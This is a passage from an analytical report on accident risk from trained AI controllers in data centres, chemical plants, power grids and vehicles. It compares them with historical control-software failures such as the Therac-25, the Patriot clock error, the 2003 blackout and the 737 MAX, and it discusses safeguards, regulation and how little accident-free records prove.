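Under what Google called direct control, its model sent settings from the cloud to the data centre every five minutes, and the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. By Google's own figures, efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when automatic control began and about 30 per cent better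 nine months later.

The data-centre system can probably be called reinforcement learning, since Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed, because it might be ordinary predictive control. The risk is much the same either way, since neural networks predicted the consequences and the program acted on their predictions.

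BCOOLER ran at two sites, a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each, it alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers ignored the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex.

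BCOOLER mainly set targets for conventional controllers to track and switched some equipment on and off. The building's own management system checked each command and could change it. If no action looked safe, BCOOLER returned control to the rule-based controls. The survey describes the project as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout, so it is not evidence that such controllers already run most large buildings.

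### A distillation column in Japan

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a JSR chemical plant. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* reports that the test lasted 840 hours. According to Yokogawa (2022), staff had been operating the valves by hand because neither PID nor more advanced conventional methods could control the column.

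The plant later became part of ENEOS Materials. In March 2023, after the controller had run the column for almost a year, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced that they would formally adopt it, which Yokogawa (2023) calls a world first. According to a copy of the announcement, Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control and eliminated off-specification products. Yokogawa's later article *"A world's first" is now routine* says the original test was part of a government-subsidised programme to demonstrate industrial safety technology.

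This is the clearest case of a trained model taking over work in a hazardous industry. The controller ran only one column, though Yokogawa's headline uses the phrase "control a chemical plant". It was compared with people, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a well-designed conventional system on a job both could handle. All these claims come from the companies that made or bought the controller.

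### What AI does in grid control rooms

Grid operators use trained models heavily for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes models that improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. A bad forecast can still do harm. If it underestimates demand, the operator may have too few power stations running.

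Control rooms have begun using language models as assistants. CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, has a tool called Genie for planned maintenance, when engineers take lines or transformers out of service. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a prototype that flags anomalies in maintenance requests and recommends next steps. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* explains that the tool divides the work among several agents so that engineers can test each one separately. One agent looks for important words in requests and their attached notes.

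OATI, which makes Genie, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool is now in production and that the operator keeps final authority. If so, a conflict Genie missed between two maintenance jobs could weaken the grid only if an engineer had approved both.

Other systems for grid control rooms are at an earlier stage. In the US, Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a group of agents that runs technical analyses and explains the results to operators. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon Web Services on tools that could help decide where to cut power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. The two organisations will test the tools in a laboratory control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools combine trained models with explicit knowledge of grid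 physics because language models sometimes invent answers.

Behr (2025) reports in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that leading language models did badly on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, ran the test, and GPT-5 scored highest. Newer models would presumably do better, but the test measures what a model can explain, so a high score wouldn't show that it should be allowed to operate a switch.

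Models that choose actions for a whole grid have mostly run in simulation. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, programs try to keep a simulated grid running through faults and changes in demand. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a later design, based on a winning entry from 2023, in which a trained model quickly picks a short list of promising actions from a store of known ones. That speed could be very useful in an emergency, when an operator may have only seconds to act. But results in simulation don't show that the program would keep a real grid running.

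There are signs that AI systems will be given more authority. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says grid operators have begun to use AI to isolate faults, and that some of these systems work much faster than people can respond, but it doesn't name the systems or say who approves their actions. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In the examples with published details, though, a person still decides, so Gartner's scenario would require either a substantial change in practice or a system that its operator hasn't described publicly.

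### Small models inside ordinary equipment

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the best general account of where AI is used in industrial plants. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance, including CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

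According to the guidance, plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business offices. Most of the predictive models detect faults, plan maintenance or advise operators. But some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run individual machines, contain trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a machine in a known safe state. CISA expects suppliers to sell more devices whose built-in AI can change how they control equipment.

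These devices could matter more than the famous projects, because one supplier can sell the same model to thousands of plants. An owner may not know the model is there. CISA therefore advises owners to demand details of any AI in the products they buy and a way to turn it off.

### How a trained controller goes wrong

A controller trained on normal operation may have almost no data from the conditions in which mistakes do the most damage. BCOOLER's engineers found a subtle version of this problem in the records of the old rule-based controller, which had nearly always taken the same actions and so left few examples of any others. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and demand alone, regardless of the proposed action.

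These predictions fitted the old data well but were useless for choosing what to do. The team found the problem, which a check of average accuracy would have missed, by testing whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when they moved a temperature target slightly.

The plant can also change after training. Chillers lose capacity as scale and dirt build up, then recover suddenly after cleaning. BCOOLER retrained every day, but on only about 300 new examples each time. On a power grid, a major storm might be the first relevant example in ten years. RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in an emergency that its training data hardly covers.

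A simulator can generate as many storms as training requires, but its designers may leave out a feature of the real grid. For example, they might omit a protective switch that disconnects one line at high load. A controller could then learn to rely on that line in emergencies, when the real switch would disconnect it. More training in the same simulator would only strengthen this reliance.

Specifying the goal is difficult too. BCOOLER had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to list them all beforehand. Some limits depended on a manager's preferences, and occasionally the limits conflicted so badly that no action was allowed. A missing limit is more dangerous than a conflict, which is at least visible, because the controller may save energy in a way that everybody assumed it wouldn't.

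Controllers that each work well alone can also cause problems together. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical game to study what happens as more participants in a grid adopt AI. RAND reports that in thousands of simulations, the grid performed well until a critical mass of operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of moves, and the others struggled to respond to moves they didn't expect.

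Tapia and colleagues found that AI could reduce efficiency when enough participants used it, their choices were unrestricted, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. This result is about how well the grid serves people overall, so it is weak evidence about blackouts. It suggests that limiting what each controller may do would protect both the controller's own plant and the grid.

Building controllers could affect a grid even if no grid operator uses AI. RAND's researchers also modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI which reduces buildings' energy use more than doubled the grid's reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. But suppose 100,000 large buildings use the same product and each can change its demand by 50 kilowatts. If they all respond to one price signal at the same moment, demand changes by

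100,000 × 50 kW = 5,000,000 kW = 5 GW,

which is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Grid operators can handle a swing of that size if they expect it. If a faulty update caused it within seconds, it could start a cascading failure on many grids. Random delays in each building would spread the change out, and a staged rollout would reveal the fault before most buildings had the update.

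### A cooling controller with a drifting sensor

A faulty sensor is a particular problem because it can make a controller look better. Suppose a data centre needs chilled water no warmer than 9°C, and its old rules set a target of 6°C. A trained controller finds that 8°C is enough. Each extra degree saves 3 per cent of the cooling energy, so the change saves 6 per cent.

Then the sensor in the water pipe starts to read too low, by an additional 0.2°C each week. A conventional controller tracks the 8°C target using this sensor. It reduces the cooling until the sensor reads 8°C again, so after w weeks the true temperature is

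8 + 0.2w °C.

After five weeks, the water reaches 9°C and the apparent saving has risen to 9 per cent. An engineer looking at the energy bill might conclude that the model is still learning. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data show the same water temperature at a lower cost.

The same drift would have affected the old rules, but the water would have taken 15 weeks to reach the limit from their 6°C target. The trained controller saved energy by using up most of the safety margin, which had also protected the data centre against bad sensors.

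| Safeguard | What it does about the drift |
|---|---|
| Fixed range for the target, 5 to 8.5°C | Nothing, because the target stays at 8°C |
| Rejection of uncertain actions | Probably nothing, because every network learned from the same false readings |
| Local limit on the measured water temperature | Nothing, because it uses the faulty sensor |
| Alarm when two water sensors differ by 0.5°C | Acts after two and a half weeks |
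| Separate thermometer in the server room | Acts after about five weeks, once the room gets too warm |
| Automatic shutdown of overheated servers | Acts last, and protects the servers by stopping the service |

Comparing sensor readings is the earliest safeguard and costs little. Without it, a reading from the room thermometer can still trigger a switch back to the old cooling rules. In week six, the 6°C target in those rules would give a true temperature of 7.2°C, which is safe. The switch leaves the sensor faulty but gives engineers about nine more weeks to find the fault.

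Luo and colleagues saw this kind of drift in practice. When only one chiller was running, its outlet sensor and the sensor in the shared pipe should have nearly agreed, but sometimes they didn't, and the gap changed abruptly after someone recalibrated the chiller's sensors. BCOOLER learned to correct for some of the error. A controller can do this only if other measurements reveal the fault, so it is safer not to rely on such learning as a safeguard.

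### Protection around the controller, and when it fails

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including continuous monitoring, two separate checks on each action, a smooth return to conventional rules, and human override. The number matters less than whether they can fail together. Suppose that when the model makes a dangerous choice, the limits miss it one time in ten, the switch to the fallback fails one time in ten, and a separate safety system fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all three happen together with probability

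0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

If the limits and the switch rely on the same faulty sensor, one may fail whenever the other does. The chance then rises tenfold, to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, although the plant still appears to have three layers.

A fallback controller may also have to take over after the trained controller has moved the plant into a state that the old rules never reached, so the switch has to be gradual, as Google's is. The old rules need maintenance too. If engineers replace a pump and retrain only the model, the fallback may be wrong when it is needed.

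A safety instrumented system gives stronger protection if it has its own sensors. It can fail because of poor maintenance, or because somebody has bypassed it after too many false alarms. CISA lists bypassing safety processes among the risks of adding AI to a plant. The system also needs a safe state to which it can move the equipment. Stopping a distillation column is usually safer than letting it overheat. A power grid has no equivalent safe state, because disconnecting a region is itself an accident, although it may save the rest of the grid.

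Manual operation is the last resort, and it depends on staff who still know how to do it. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills, overlook warnings that the AI also missed, or misread its output. False alarms also distract operators. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including what they can hear and feel near the machine.

That kind of check requires somebody near the machine. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck* describes Yggdrasil, a Norwegian oil and gas project more than 150 kilometres offshore that operators will run from a control room on land. Its design combines AI with conventional control logic and leaves final authority with people. But technicians may have to fly hundreds of kilometres by helicopter to fix something by hand at such a site.

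### What governments ask of operators

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in its decisions. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Where a model does change how equipment runs, they recommend setting points at which a person must intervene and thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise owners to test the model away from live equipment first, and to consider whether an established technology would work just as well.

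This advice is sensible, and Google's data-centre safeguards already matched much of it in 2018, but it is voluntary. Human approval also works badly for decisions that take less than a second, and CISA acknowledges that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice. For those decisions, physical limits and independent shutdown equipment will protect people better than requiring approval.

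The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers have to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Deciding what counts as a safety component is difficult. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst pipe clearly qualifies, but one that adjusts pumps to save electricity might not, even though its mistakes could also burst a pipe.

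### How little a clean record would prove

The published successes are weak evidence of how often these controllers will cause accidents. If a controller with a constant accident rate runs for T years without an accident, the highest plausible rate, at the 95 per cent confidence level, is about 3/T a year. One accident-free year on the distillation column would therefore be compatible with a rate as high as three accidents a year. Showing that the rate is below one accident in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of accident-free operation, added up across many similar controllers.

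Nobody can currently add up those years because companies don't have to publish every use. RAND urges regulators to require power companies to report any AI in the electricity system. Those reports would show how many controllers there are, but not how many near misses occur. If a safety system shuts down a column before anything leaks, the public may never hear of it, and the plant's records may show only a few hours of lost production.

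In the cooling example, the cause could also remain hidden inside the company if operators blamed the bad sensor and never mentioned that a model had used up the margin. CISA recommends that logs distinguish an AI system's decisions from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators could then at least tell whether the model had moved the plant towards its limit before the sensor failed.

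## What failed control software has done in the past

Trained controllers have too short a record to show how often they will fail, but failures in older control software have injured and killed people for decades. These failures could serve as what forecasters call a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. If the new systems are similar enough to the old ones, the past failures give a rough idea of how much harm a failure does, how long its cause stays hidden and which safeguards would have stopped it.

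Engineers wrote most of this software by hand, so the older accidents show how badly control software can fail even when no AI is involved. Self-driving cars are the main exception, since trained models help steer and brake them.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine that AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, sold to hospitals in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The best account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

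The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a filter then absorbed most of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the rest of the form. The program had already begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for corrections only in the first part of that time. It missed her correction and kept the X-ray settings for the beam, while another part of the program read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron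 position. This kind of bug is called a race condition, because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose much lower than prescribed, so the operator pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died within three weeks.

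After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the trigger in April by working through the keystrokes with the operator. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL engineer still couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the keystrokes had to be typed quickly.

The sixth overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different bug. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter couldn't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the counter went back to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications from the overdose.

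The overdoses therefore killed two or three people, depending on how one counts the Yakima patient. Nobody knows which bugs caused the first three.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, also contained the bug from Tyler. At the University of Chicago, each new class of students set it off by typing unconventionally, and the machine blew fuses as often as three times a week. The bug hurt nobody there because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL left many of these hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. The same bug rarely runs in one machine with a safeguard and another without it, so the Therac-25 is unusually good evidence of how much interlocks help.

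AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and didn't justify the number. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch that it could not show to be faulty. It modified the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Meanwhile, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent device to measure the turntable's position. In February 1987, about 17 months later and after four more overdoses, AECL announced that it would add one.

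### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran failed to track the missile and did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the battery's clock. After the radar detected an object, the software predicted where a Scud would be at the next radar pulse and searched only there. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and converted to seconds by multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer kept only the digits that fit in 24 bits, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every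 tenth of a second counted.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. In that time it covers

1,676 × 0.34 ≈ 570 metres.

The auditors' table gives 687 metres, which implies a faster missile, travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. The difference hardly matters, because they estimated that the Patriot battery would lose track of a Scud after only 20 hours of continuous running, when the shift was 137 metres.

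In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Skeel pointed out a gap in this account. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by the same tiny proportion, the errors almost cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Skeel found that programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion routine to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The software was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the full 0.34-second error remained instead of mostly cancelling.

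The Army knew about the problem before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February and five days later warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would leave a battery on for that long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, users could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

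The bug explains why the battery did not engage the Scud. But a working battery might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because experts seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, as Skeel mentions.

### The blackout of August 2003

A failure that began in Ohio on 14 August 2003 left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. FirstEnergy, the utility there, relied on software to sound an alarm in its control room when a line failed or neared its limit, but the alarms stopped working at about 14:14.

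The cause was another race condition. The Register (2004) reported that two processes had gained permission to change the same data at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two processes could collide only within a window of a few milliseconds.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for a failure of the alarms, so the operators took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:41 the server running the stalled alarm program failed. Its software, including that program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The alarms were still frozen after technicians restarted the first server, but the technicians saw that every program was running and didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

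Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. None was overloaded, and the first was carrying 44 per cent of its rated power. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility had telephoned at 14:32 about an earlier fault on one of the three, but the operator trusted his screens, which showed nothing unusual. The control room first told the technicians about the alarms at 15:42, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms had failed. The wider cascading failure began about 24 minutes later.

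*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, such as the failure to keep trees away from the lines, and does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. This is fair, but the bug still mattered. Although the software didn't disconnect anything, its failure took away the operators' chance to notice three failures and respond, perhaps by cutting off some customers in Ohio to protect the rest. The regional grid coordinator might have caught the problem, but its own modelling software was out of action for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on.

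Engineers needed about two months to find the bug. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that FirstEnergy completed a fix on 19 November and that the supplier, GE, sent a warning and a fix to its 100-plus other customers the next day. Presumably many of them had been running software with the same undetected bug for years. Estimates of the blackout's cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

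### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, more than any other failure here. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 20 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, part of the plane's flight control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, could not stop the plane from crashing into the sea, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off the same program on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

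MCAS followed its requirements, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did, and had no coding error like those in the Therac-25. Its requirements let it act on data from a single sensor. Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have revealed that they disagreed, and Boeing added that comparison before the aircraft returned to service.

The Lion Air aircraft had behaved in the same way on its previous flight. That crew switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. Nine days after the first crash, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false reading. Four months before the second crash, the regulator therefore knew roughly what had happened in the first, but its remedy depended on pilots recognising the problem and acting correctly within a very short time.

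### Automatic equipment that did what its owners wanted

Two recent events on power grids involved a lot of automatic behaviour and little or no faulty software. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within about a minute and a half. Data centres in the area have backup power for such dips. NERC's review found that some of the backup systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, disconnected from the grid until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor, disappeared from the grid almost at once.

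The frequency and voltage of the grid rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down, but there was no blackout. The backup systems protected the computers as intended, and no single system had a bug. The trouble arose because many data centres had similar settings, which made their responses correlated, and nobody had considered what would happen if they all disconnected together. This is the closest real event to the hypothetical case of 100,000 buildings changing their demand at the same moment.

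The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described a cascade of rising voltage. Many solar and wind plants ran in a mode that didn't adjust to the voltage, and some conventional power stations did less to control it than expected. As the voltage rose, automatic protection disconnected generators, which raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. Some generators disconnected before the voltage reached the level that should have triggered their protection.

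ENTSO-E did not identify a software bug or a trained model as the cause. Software mattered only in the broad sense that the control modes and protection settings engineers had chosen acted faster than any operator could. Counting Iberia as a software failure on that basis would mean counting nearly every modern blackout as one. Both events are still relevant to machine-learning controllers, because adding many automatic systems to a grid can cause trouble even when each one works correctly.

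### Cars that trained models drive

Road vehicles are the best place to look for physical accidents involving a learned model. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an opinion article by a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States by 2023. The number includes deaths involving driver-assistance systems, which require a person to stay alert. A link doesn't establish that the AI caused a death, and the article includes no estimate of how many deaths human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

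In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the car's path. It also had no way to recognise a pedestrian who wasn't near a crossing.

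Learned perception was only part of the failure. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms. The car's factory-installed emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving, and the human driver, the remaining safeguard, was looking at a phone.

In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle. IEEE Spectrum reports that the car's model had estimated where the back should be from the dimensions of a normal bus. The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had located the bus correctly, but the model rejected the measurement. MCAS relied on one faulty sensor, but this crash shows that adding sensors helps only if the software combines their readings sensibly.

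In October 2023, another driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars later that month, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

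Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the violations continued after Waymo had installed an earlier correction. This kind of recall is a remote update that can reach thousands of cars quickly, but every car shares the same mistake until the repair works. IEEE Spectrum describes a small shared failure in which 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre at the same time and blocked a road.

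### What the accidents have in common

The table compares the Tempe crash with the Therac-25 overdoses, the Patriot failure, the 2003 blackout and the 737 MAX crashes.

| Case | Fault | Missing safeguard | Toll | When someone understood the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Race condition, and a counter that returned to zero | Hardware interlock | 6 overdoses, 2 or 3 deaths | 10 months after the first overdose for one bug, 19 for the other |
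| Patriot, 1991 | Clock error that grew with running time | Stated limit on running time | 28 deaths | Before the attack |
| Blackout, 2003 | Race condition that froze the alarms | Alarm for a failed alarm system | 50 million people without power | About 2 months afterwards |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Reliance on one sensor | Comparison with the second sensor | 346 deaths | Within days of the first crash |
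| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian's path lost at each new classification | Independent emergency braking | 1 death | About 2 months afterwards |

The death tolls depended mostly on how many people one controller could harm. The Therac-25 could harm one patient at a time, while MCAS could harm everyone on an aircraft. Each 737 MAX crash passed the 100-death threshold, and the blackout passed the $1 billion threshold, but none of the five failures came close to catastrophic scale. Since ordinary control software has already caused large losses, it would not be very surprising if AI-written control software did too.

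Most of the failures also gave some warning. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way. The Therac-25's users had plenty of warnings, but those who received them didn't know about each other. AECL told the hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although patients in Georgia and Ontario had already suffered them. One clinic sometimes averaged 40 minor malfunctions a day, so its staff stopped worrying about error messages.

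The Patriot and 737 MAX failures are more worrying in a way, because people found the cause quickly and the deaths happened anyway. Finding a bug does no good until a correction reaches the machines, and a written warning is a poor substitute if it depends on someone interpreting a vague phrase or reacting perfectly in an emergency. A modern company can send out fixes, including bad ones, much faster than the Army could deliver tapes to a war zone. The Patriot's new time routine shows that a partial correction may be worse than none.

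Each of these systems also had a single point of failure, whether a sensor, an alarm or an inattentive driver. FirstEnergy had a backup server, but it inherited the stalled program, so the same fault disabled both servers. The Therac-20 shows that one independent safeguard can turn a lethal bug into a nuisance, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Such safeguards may be getting rarer. Looking back after 30 years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

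### Whether this record says much about AI

One objection to using these accidents as a guide is that most of the programs were deterministic, so the same inputs at the same moments always gave the same result. Once Hager knew the right keystrokes, he could produce the fault at will. AECL corrected the second bug by storing a fixed number where the program had been adding one. A trained model has no single line to correct, so its developers usually have to retrain it or build a rule around it, and either may change its behaviour in other situations.

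Conventional software and trained models do differ, but by less than it sounds. Race conditions depend on timing that operators can't see, so in practice they look random. AECL's engineers tried for a day to reproduce one and failed, and the one in FirstEnergy's software was hidden in millions of lines of code. A trained model can be deterministic too, if its developers freeze it, but it differs from conventional software because nobody can tell from reading it how it will respond to an articulated bus.

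The objection is also weak when applied to AI-written code, which is an ordinary program once installed. A language model could easily write a race condition or a counter that overflows, and either would behave as it did in the Therac-25. The older accidents are therefore a good guide to how AI-written control code might fail, but a weaker guide to machine-learning controllers, for which cars are a better comparison.

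Not all of the old programs went through strict certification, which weakens the objection that the record is too optimistic because AI-written code could escape such certification. The 737 MAX's regulator did approve its design, but the Therac-25 faced much less scrutiny. According to Leveson and Turner, one programmer wrote its software over several years with very little documentation. The US medical regulator, the FDA, asked AECL only to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to products already on the market. Some early control software was probably less carefully made than what a coding agent would produce today under a competent engineer.

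A more serious problem is that investigators write long reports about accidents that kill people, while hardly anyone writes about a fuse that blew at a university. A list of famous accidents therefore greatly exaggerates the harm a typical software fault does. It also leaves out the deaths that software prevented, for example by braking before a driver noticed a child. But many harmful failures never become public. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. Nobody can say whether the record exaggerates the severity of failures more than it undercounts them.

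To turn the record into a rate, one also needs to know how much the machines were used. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and the commercial version became available in late 1982. By January 1987 they could have run for at most about

11 × 4.2 ≈ 46 machine-years.

Six overdoses in that time make at least one for every eight machine-years, which is a terrible rate. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in its first two years. If the others were as busy, the eleven machines treated roughly 11,500 people, and about one in 1,900 received an overdose, which sounds less alarming but describes the same accidents. The hospital in Tyler could not have detected the danger from its own experience, because treating 500 patients without an accident is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 500, or about one in 167.

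For most control software even this rough calculation is impossible, because nobody counts the hours that it runs. Robotaxis are better, since companies and regulators record their mileage. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does better, a company would need about

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

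without a single death. A fleet of thousands of cars can cover that distance within a few years. But the company will have changed the software many times along the way, as the Army changed the Patriot's six times during one short war, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about the new one.

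## Whether an accidental failure could reach catastrophic scale

Ordinary control software has already caused large losses, so an accident involving AI could plausibly do the same. It would be much harder for an accident to kill 10,000 people, and harder still for one to threaten civilisation. The word "catastrophic" can obscure the difference between the last two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, which is hundreds of times as many as 10,000.

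Most software failures stop a service without directly hurting anyone. The accidents that seem most able to kill thousands are long blackouts and releases of poison from chemical plants. Both have happened without AI, so there is some evidence about how deadly they are.

### How many people blackouts kill

The official death toll in New York City from the August 2003 blackout was six, mostly from carbon monoxide. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared the city's deaths with the number expected from the season, the weather and long-term trends. It found that accidental deaths were 122 per cent higher than expected and deaths from disease 25 per cent higher. Together, these came to about 90 extra deaths, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012), or 15 times the official toll.

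*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists suggested reasons for the deaths, including stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Fewer than a fifth of the 50 million people who lost power were in New York, so the whole blackout probably killed more than 100.

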